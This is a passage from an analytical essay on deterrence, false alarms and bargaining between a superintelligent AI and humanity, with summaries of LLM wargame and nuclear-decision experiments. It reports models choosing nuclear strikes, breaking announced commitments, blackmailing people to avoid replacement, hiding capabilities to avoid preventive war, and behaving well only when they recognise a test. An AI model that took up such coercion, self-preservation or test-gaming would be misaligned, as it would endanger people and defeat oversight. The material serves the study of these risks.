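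If each side forgives one third of raids, a mistaken raid leads to two reprisals on average before peace returns. If each side makes a mistake in 1 per cent of months, both average about 2,970.

A longer memory does not allow much more forgiveness. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) considers a simpler game in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. A player that remembers only the last round can forgive at most 1 − c/b of hostile acts. A player that counts hostile acts over the last n rounds must lower its chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each one. If b is three times c and the player remembers three rounds, it must answer a single hostile act with a probability of at least one in nine in each of those rounds. The minimum response is therefore one third of a reprisal on average, the same as with a one-round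 memory, but spread over three rounds.

An opponent can exploit forgiveness that follows a predictable pattern. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two raids in a row, so an opponent can raid every other month without provoking retaliation. With the payoffs above, the raider would average 4,000 a month and its victim 1,500. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, propose that the side that made the mistake repair it. In the month after its mistaken raid, it raids again while the other side retaliates. The next month, it keeps the peace while the other side retaliates again, and then both return to peace. Each collects 6,000 over the three months, so neither profits from the mistake.

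This works only if the side at fault knows it was at fault. Yi and his co-authors derive their rule for players who see every move correctly. If an AI mistakes storm damage for sabotage, no human has made a wrong move, so nobody knows there is anything to repair.

### When retaliation is final

Forgiveness limits the harm of a mistake by ending the cycle of retaliation that follows, so it cannot help if the first retaliation destroys humanity. An AI could still ignore some apparent attacks at random, but this would weaken its threat to retaliate.

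Suppose the AI mistakes something harmless for an attack once every ten years on average. If it left a third of apparent attacks unanswered, people would have a 6.7 per cent chance of being destroyed each year and about a 25 per cent chance of surviving 20 years. To reduce the danger to 0.5 per cent a year, the AI would have to leave 95 per cent of apparent attacks unanswered, including real ones. The company in the earlier example would then expect to lose only 4 units by building a rival worth 30.

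Even a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent becomes large over time. The chance of getting through a century is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, and the chance of getting through a thousand years is below 1 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, the two sides would have to keep the yearly risk to about 0.1 per cent. These figures assume a constant risk, but the two sides might reduce it by learning from false alarms that did no harm.

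### What stopped the nuclear false alarms

The United States and the Soviet Union had such alarms during the Cold War. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles, then called again to say it was 2,200. According to an account in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brzezinski was one minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. (The Arms Control Association dates the episode to June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused a separate alarm.) In the 1979 alarm, software for simulating a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning display. The commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the system, later acknowledged that the exact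 failure could not be reproduced.

On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system reported the launch of a few American missiles. Its satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm. He waited for other evidence of an attack before passing the warning up the chain of command, and no such evidence came.

In these cases the officers had a second source of evidence and a few minutes to use it. In 1979, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, American radars and satellites that worked independently of the faulty display showed no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes to rule out an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if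 relations had been more tense.

According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), American warning centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980, and judged that fewer than 100 a year concerned potential threats to North America. If an AI faced 100 equally serious alarms a year, it would have to wrongly act on no more than one in 20,000 of them to keep the yearly risk of a mistaken war at or below 0.5 per cent.

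The absence of a nuclear exchange during the Cold War is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of accidental war had been 0.5 per cent a year, the superpowers would have had an 82 per cent chance of avoiding one for forty years. At 2 per cent a year, they would still have had a 45 per cent chance.

An AI might find it harder to get a second source of evidence. A missile gives off heat and reflects radar whoever launches it, but an intrusion into a data centre may leave traces only in computers that the intruders have already altered. But the AI might have more time to decide. American commanders had to decide quickly because a real attack would have destroyed many of their weapons on the ground, whereas an AI with hidden copies of itself would lose little by waiting.

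### Disagreement about who would win

As Wei Dai pointed out, two sides that disagree about who would win a war may find no deal that satisfies both. A smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a deal when the war would destroy less. Suppose the AI is certain to win and a war would destroy 1 per cent of all resources. The AI could get 99 per cent by fighting, so it would leave people at most 1 per cent in a deal. People who wrongly believed they had a 2 per cent chance of winning would expect almost 2 per cent from a war and would refuse. If a war would destroy 20 per cent, the AI would accept a deal that left people up to 20 per cent, and they would refuse that much only if they put their chance of winning above 25 per cent. These calculations leave out people's fear of dying in the war, which would make them more willing to accept a deal.

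Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives several reasons why people would misjudge an AI's strength. Developers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, and nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. The war might be fought through computer networks, where there is little past experience, and biological and chemical weapons might not affect an AI at all. An AI also develops its strategies in training, without anyone writing them down, and it can behave differently in a new situation than it did in tests, especially if it can recognise a test.

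Uncertainty about who would win does not cause a war if both sides arrive at the same estimate of their chances. Goldstein accepts this but expects their estimates to differ, because humans and AIs may analyse the same data with different methods. He also expects people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AIs as tools that will always obey may put humanity's chance of winning at 100 per cent and see no reason to bargain.

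His paper is about AIs of roughly human ability, so the outcome of a war would be uncertain. In the running case, the AI would win a war and probably knows it, so humans would make most of the errors. People could also misjudge how much the AI can observe, how it interprets its own red line, and how long it will tolerate something before it acts.

### Why neither side would simply tell the truth

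Each side has a reason to mislead the other, so they can't resolve their ignorance just by agreeing to share what they know. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes this incentive as part of one of Fearon's two main explanations for war.

In the earlier example, people could get up to 15 per cent of all resources in a deal if their emergency system had an even chance of working. If the AI thought the system would work nine times out of ten, they could get up to 27 per cent. People would therefore claim a nine-in-ten chance whether or not it was true, and the AI would have reason to doubt them even if it was.

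The AI has a similar reason to exaggerate its willingness to punish. The company in the earlier example complies only if it thinks the AI is more than 37.5 per cent likely to punish it after tracing its project. An AI would announce that it punishes every crossing whether it would actually punish half of them or a tenth.

Looking weak is sometimes an advantage. An AI that is early in its development, when people could still stop it, might hide its progress to avoid a preventive war, and people building a rival AI would hide theirs.

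Demonstrations are harder to fake than announcements, but they can use up the ability they prove. Testing a nuclear bomb doesn't make a country's next bomb less destructive, but if an AI proved that it could shut down a power grid by exploiting a software flaw, engineers would fix the flaw. People would have the same problem if they wanted to prove that their emergency system worked. Even punishing a company for a secret project would reveal that the AI could see the project, and the next company would hide its work differently. Both sides would therefore keep their best weapons and sensors secret, although each would most need to know about the other's to judge how a war would end.

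### Would a superintelligence make such mistakes?

A superintelligence would presumably interpret warning data better than the systems of 1979 and 1983 did, and might see through most human bluffs. Some evidence suggests that better observation helps keep the peace. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites a finding that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in high-casualty military disputes, though these states also tend to be rich and powerful, which may account for part of the difference. The same post argues that better prediction probably wouldn't reduce hidden information, because states would respond by making themselves harder to predict.

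People trying to deceive an AI could deliberately make their choices unpredictable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that opponents in war learn to vary their choices, so that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. If a group draws lots to decide which of ten sites will house a forbidden project, an AI that can search only three of them has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Greater intelligence would improve those odds only if it allowed the AI to search more sites or find clues that the group failed to hide.

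Other human acts are ambiguous even when nobody is hiding anything. A new data centre could serve hospitals or train a rival AI, and its owners may not have decided which. Suppose one computing project in 10,000 is a forbidden rival, and the AI recognises 99 per cent of rivals but wrongly flags one innocent project in 1,000. Among 10,000 projects, it would flag about ten innocent ones and one rival, so only about 9 per cent of the projects it flagged would be rivals. A careful AI would treat a flag as a reason to investigate rather than punish, but investigation takes time and may not reveal what the owners intend.

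Even if the AI never made a mistake, people's mistakes could lead it to retaliate. For example, if it moved copies of itself between data centres for maintenance, people might think it was preparing for war. If they tried to destroy it out of fear, it would correctly conclude that they had crossed its red line. If this happened in 0.5 per cent of years and the AI's response was final, the peace would last no longer than if the AI itself mistook something harmless for an attack at the same rate.

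Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* warns that automated decision-making could make it harder for states to send and read signals, and notes that people tend to see intentions where none exist. An AI could reduce this danger by announcing its movements in advance and behaving as predictably as possible, if people believed the announcements.

### Preventing a mistaken war

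**Communication.** A direct line between the AI and governments would let each side ask about an incident before reacting to it. The line would have to work in a crisis and reach people with the authority to act. After the alarm of 1979, the American and Soviet governments had a working channel but used it mainly to argue. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter about its "tremendous danger". The American government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviet government answered that it was not satisfied.

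A message also has to contain something the other side can check. If a power cut makes the AI think there is a 50 per cent chance that a government has attacked it, a denial doesn't change that estimate, because guilty and innocent governments would both deny it. But suppose an innocent government would always let the AI's instruments examine the power station, while a guilty one would do so only 20 per cent of the time. Access would then lower the AI's suspicion to about 17 per cent. In the earlier assurance game, the AI gained by attacking only if its suspicion was above one third, so it would have no reason to attack.

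Because the AI is far more capable than people, it can check much of what they tell it, but they may be unable to tell whether its explanations are true or merely persuasive. A government can also vouch only for itself, not for every laboratory and armed group in the world.

An AI that can survive the attack it fears can delay its response while it verifies an alarm. Waiting would do little to weaken its threat, since a company that expects to exist next year will still fear punishment next year. If each check lets through one false alarm in ten, three independent checks let through one in a thousand. The screens that showed the false attack at three American command centres in 1979 were not independent, because all three were showing information from NORAD's display.

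A more capable AI can delay more easily, but it can also leave people with less time. Goldstein notes that errors become more common when decisions are faster, and that an AI could force people to decide very quickly. People might then be tempted to automate their own retaliation. The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation with the Dead Hand system, although a few officers in a bunker still had to give the final launch order.

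Limited reprisals can keep a mistake from becoming fatal, though it will still do damage. To keep reprisals proportionate, both sides need a rough idea of what counts as an equal response. Goldstein points out that tit-for-tat depends on this kind of symmetry, and an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory to compare with human ones. He suggests adapting a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard and publishing price lists, which might match each human city with a particular group of computers.

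Without an agreed scale, reprisals can grow. If each side overestimates the harm it has suffered by 20 per cent and repays it in full, the tenth reprisal is about six times as large as the original injury. If each side instead repays 80 per cent of the harm it thinks it has suffered, every reprisal is 4 per cent smaller than the last, and they slowly die down. The AI could follow such a rule despite its superiority, but people could not make it do so.

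Third-party verification requires an investigator whom both sides trust and who can understand the evidence. An international agency could examine a damaged power station and report to the AI, because engineers understand power stations. But it could not similarly assure people about the AI's intentions unless it could interpret the AI's inner workings. A second AI of similar ability might be able to interpret them, but people would have to trust that AI too, and it might share the first one's goals or hope to benefit from a war.

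**Inspection.** The AI could inspect human laboratories far more easily than people could inspect the AI. People could still look for large physical preparations, since factories, power stations and fleets of drones take up space and give off heat. Inspectors who visited 5 per cent of sites at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one forbidden site if there were 20, but only a 5 per cent chance if there were just one. They would therefore be most likely to detect a large military build-up and least likely to detect preparations for an attack that needed only software or one hidden factory.

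Goldstein also recommends better benchmarks, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence in ways closer to human reasoning. People would have to do most of this early, as with his limits on AI growth.

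## How current AI models behave under threat and in simulated conflicts

Nobody has observed an AI that could win a war against humanity. Researchers have studied language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them play games and act out staged conflicts. These experiments show how particular models respond to a written description of a conflict in which they have nothing real to lose. They cannot show what a superintelligence would do, since it could have different goals and have been trained differently. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is similarly limited in what it claims about humans, since its main aim is not to show that models behave as leaders or states do.

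Developers have replaced most of the models used in these experiments, and the oldest results are already out of date. The experiments can still test some general assumptions, such as that AI systems default to restraint or that a model's past conduct predicts what it will do next.

### Forgiveness in repeated games

If an AI never forgave, one mistake would lead to permanent conflict. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this in which GPT-4 played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simple program that made the hostile move only in the first round and cooperated afterwards. GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result was the same whether the payoffs were in points, dollars or coins, and whatever the researchers called the two moves.

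The rules of the game partly explain this. GPT-4 knew how many rounds there would be, and a player who knows which round is the last has no reason to cooperate in any of them, by the backward reasoning of the chain store game. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would be hostile only once, it was hostile in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round. GPT-4 accepted that excuse without checking it, whereas an AI guarding a red line would have to consider whether real attackers were using the same excuse.

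Other early models were more forgiving. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested models in 100-round games against opponents that were hostile in random rounds. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and seldom retaliated when the opponent was hostile in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) compared models from different companies over nearly 32,000 moves. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier truce game over data centres. The models knew that each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. The table shows how often a model kept the peace in the round after its opponent raided it without provocation.

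| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending each round | 15.5% | 3.4% | did not play |
| 25% chance of ending each round | 18.5% | 1.7% | did not play |
| 10%, with a random player always present | 23.4% | 11.0% | did not play |
| 10%, mostly against other language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

If there is a 10 per cent chance that the match ends before any reprisal, the share of raids that a side can safely forgive falls from one third to about 26 per cent. In the last tournament, both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku forgave more than that. They lost little because few of their opponents tried to exploit them, and all three language models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of their moves. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often in that tournament as in the first, so these rates depend on the setting as well as the model.

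The models also differed in how they behaved when future rounds were unlikely. In another tournament, each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.25, below the 0.5 that a lasting peace requires with these payoffs. Gemini kept the peace in only 2.2 per cent of its moves, while GPT-4o mini did so in 95.7 per cent. Strategies that scored well gained players from one phase to the next, and by the end Gemini held 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini had none. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the results may be due to chance, but this one is too large for that. Gemini behaved like the AI in the economic models, which keeps the peace only while it expects to benefit from it later, whereas GPT-4o mini kept the peace even when that made it easy to exploit.

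### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

A longer game gives models more chances to threaten and deceive. In an early example, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reported a wargame in which all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and a total of 329 turns.

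Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to full nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

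At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of games. Claude reached it in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures slightly overstate actual use because they include every choice at or above that level, including threats against cities without a launch. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

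Threats did not seem to restrain the models much. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent escalated less on the next turn after 27 per cent of them, and as much or more after the rest. Using nuclear weapons worked no better. Opponents backed down 18 per cent of the time according to the paper's main text, or in 4 of 28 cases (14 per cent) according to its appendix.

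These numbers are weaker evidence against deterrence than they look. The measure counts a threat as a failure even if it made the opponent stay where it was, so it suits compellence better than deterrence. It would also help to know how often opponents backed down when nobody had threatened them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, but in games without a deadline it rarely followed through. Its opponents therefore discounted what it said, as the theory of reputation predicts.

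### What the models announced and what they did

Payne placed the options on a scale that the models could not see and counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other. By this measure, GPT-5.2 did what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of cases at the lowest levels of escalation, but in the middle of the scale, which includes nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes, it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases.

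The scale probably exaggerates this contrast. From peace up to all-out conventional war, neighbouring options are at most ten points apart, so a model that announced limited sanctions and then opened artillery fire would still count as honest. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one step there counts as deception. Even so, an AI that kept its small promises and broke a large one would be especially dangerous in the running case, where people would have mostly small promises to judge it by.

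GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games did not carry over to games with a deadline, so its record in the first kind was misleading. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, usually because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. In one of these, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. The games with deadlines also had different stories about what was at stake, so the deadlines may not be the only cause of the change.

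Credibility did not guarantee peace either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, but they reached nuclear escalation by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so this is closer to an anecdote than a finding, but it fits the distinction between threats and assurances, in which the effect of credibility depends on whether the other side believes you will attack or believes you will hold back.

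### How the rules shaped the results

The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the way Payne simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme, but never with a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three full nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the game ended before it could explain or make amends. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

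The post also objects that the game rewarded aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a model trying to win had a reason to escalate regardless of its views on nuclear weapons. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. A model that attacked first in that scenario was acting on this warning, so the attack is little evidence of whether it would fear a surprise attack without one.

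*Age of LLM* (2026) shows how the rules of a simulated conflict can make its results misleading about deterrence. In its strategy game, models launched nuclear weapons in 78 per cent of matches under the later rules, and no match ended in mutual destruction. The paper first described this as a failure of deterrence, but later withdrew that description because launches were secret. Deterrence could hardly have worked, since the losing side had no signal to respond to and no chance to retaliate.

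In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models without a reward for winning. They gave the models 151 scenarios written by experts and asked them to choose what a named country should do from a fixed list. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. This suggests that Payne's rules had a lot to do with his results. It does not refute those results, because a single multiple-choice question leaves out the pressure that builds up over a long crisis.

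The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike, but not always. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes models choose their words partly at random. Random punishment can still deter, but an AI this erratic could not give people much assurance, because it might ignore a harmless act one day and respond to the same act with a threat the next.

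Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases. On average, models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' policies.

### Striking an opponent that cannot strike back

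In the running case, humans cannot win a war or do much to punish an attack. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a similar scenario. Each advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none. A launch would win the game at once, and the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win.

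Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level, or so far ahead that it would win anyway. Each model faced each version 30 times. The table gives the share of runs in which each model launched.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning | Winning, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
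| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83–100% | 100% | 87–100% |

When the instructions were in English, four models launched in every run in which Alpha was about to win anyway. Some of the reasoning behind such launches resembles Saklakov's calculation that an attack with no downside is worth making to remove even a tiny remaining risk. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in most of the runs it was losing and in none of the others. Nobody could punish a launch, so fear of punishment cannot explain why it held back.

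Some of the restraint seems to come from moral considerations that the models raised themselves. In 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet was already winning. It launched in one of the 13 where its reasoning mentioned civilians or other moral concerns, and in 11 of the other 17. Touchent notes that the model generated its reasoning and decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint. If moral considerations did cause it, the result would support the critics of Soares who think that even a weak preference for human survival could decide what an AI does when it has little to gain from an attack.

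When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the winning scenario rose from 40 to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. The conflict was the same each time, so the model's restraint depended heavily on the language it reasoned in. People living beside a powerful AI would want its restraint to depend on what they did, which would require a more stable preference than the one seen here.

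GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear studies. It launched in nearly all of Touchent's runs, reached the nuclear level in all of Payne's deadline games, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. Any one of these studies, read alone, would give a badly mistaken idea of how the model behaves.

### Models that threaten people

In those studies the models represented countries. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran an experiment closer to the running case in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Models that faced replacement could blackmail the people responsible, which is a small-scale policy of conditional retaliation.

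*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes an appendix with passages from Anthropic's account of its experiments. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have killed someone. Anthropic attributed this behavior to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion. At the time, it knew of no such case outside experiments.

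A model that resorted to blackmail once in a hundred runs would meet the standard of "at least some willingness." The finding shows that models can arrive at conditional threats without being told to, but not that they usually would. The researchers also chose the situation, and a model in ordinary use might rarely have both a reason to blackmail someone and the means to do it.

A blackmailing model also has the same credibility problem as the AI in the running case, because exposing an employee's secret gains the model nothing once the company has replaced it. The employee has little assurance that complying will end the threats, since a model that still has the secret can threaten him again.

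Anthropic noted that its blackmail scenario involved an imminent danger to the model and that other models might act against people who posed a more distant one. In the language of war, the first kind of action is pre-emptive and the second is preventive. Preventive action would matter more for a long peace, since people who live beside an AI for decades will always be able to do something that might eventually threaten it.

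### Why good behaviour in a test proves little

A model may behave differently in any of these experiments if it knows it is being tested. Touchent's instructions described the situation as an academic simulation. He chose this framing because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when the same decision was a move in a game. Launching in the game may therefore not show that a model is dangerous.

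A model's restraint in tests is just as hard to interpret. Suppose people think a model is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. A peaceful model never attacks in a test, and a hostile one that cannot recognise tests attacks in 40 per cent of them. After ten tests without an attack, people can be more than 99 per cent sure that the model is peaceful. But suppose a hostile model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It then attacks in only 4 per cent of tests, and after ten peaceful results people should be only about 60 per cent sure. Reaching 99 per cent would take more than a hundred tests without an attack.

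The calculation also assumes that all the tests resemble the situation that matters. GPT-5.2 could have passed any number of open-ended games and still launched a nuclear attack in the first game with a deadline. Testers can vary deadlines, languages and stakes, but they cannot give a model a real opportunity to defeat humanity, and a fake opportunity is informative only if the model believes it is real.

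*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's introduction to a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, describes two sources of evidence besides tests before release. Developers can monitor a model while people are using it and investigate when something goes wrong. Both show what a model does when the consequences are real. In the running case, though, the AI could restrict what people saw, and an investigation after a first strike would come too late.
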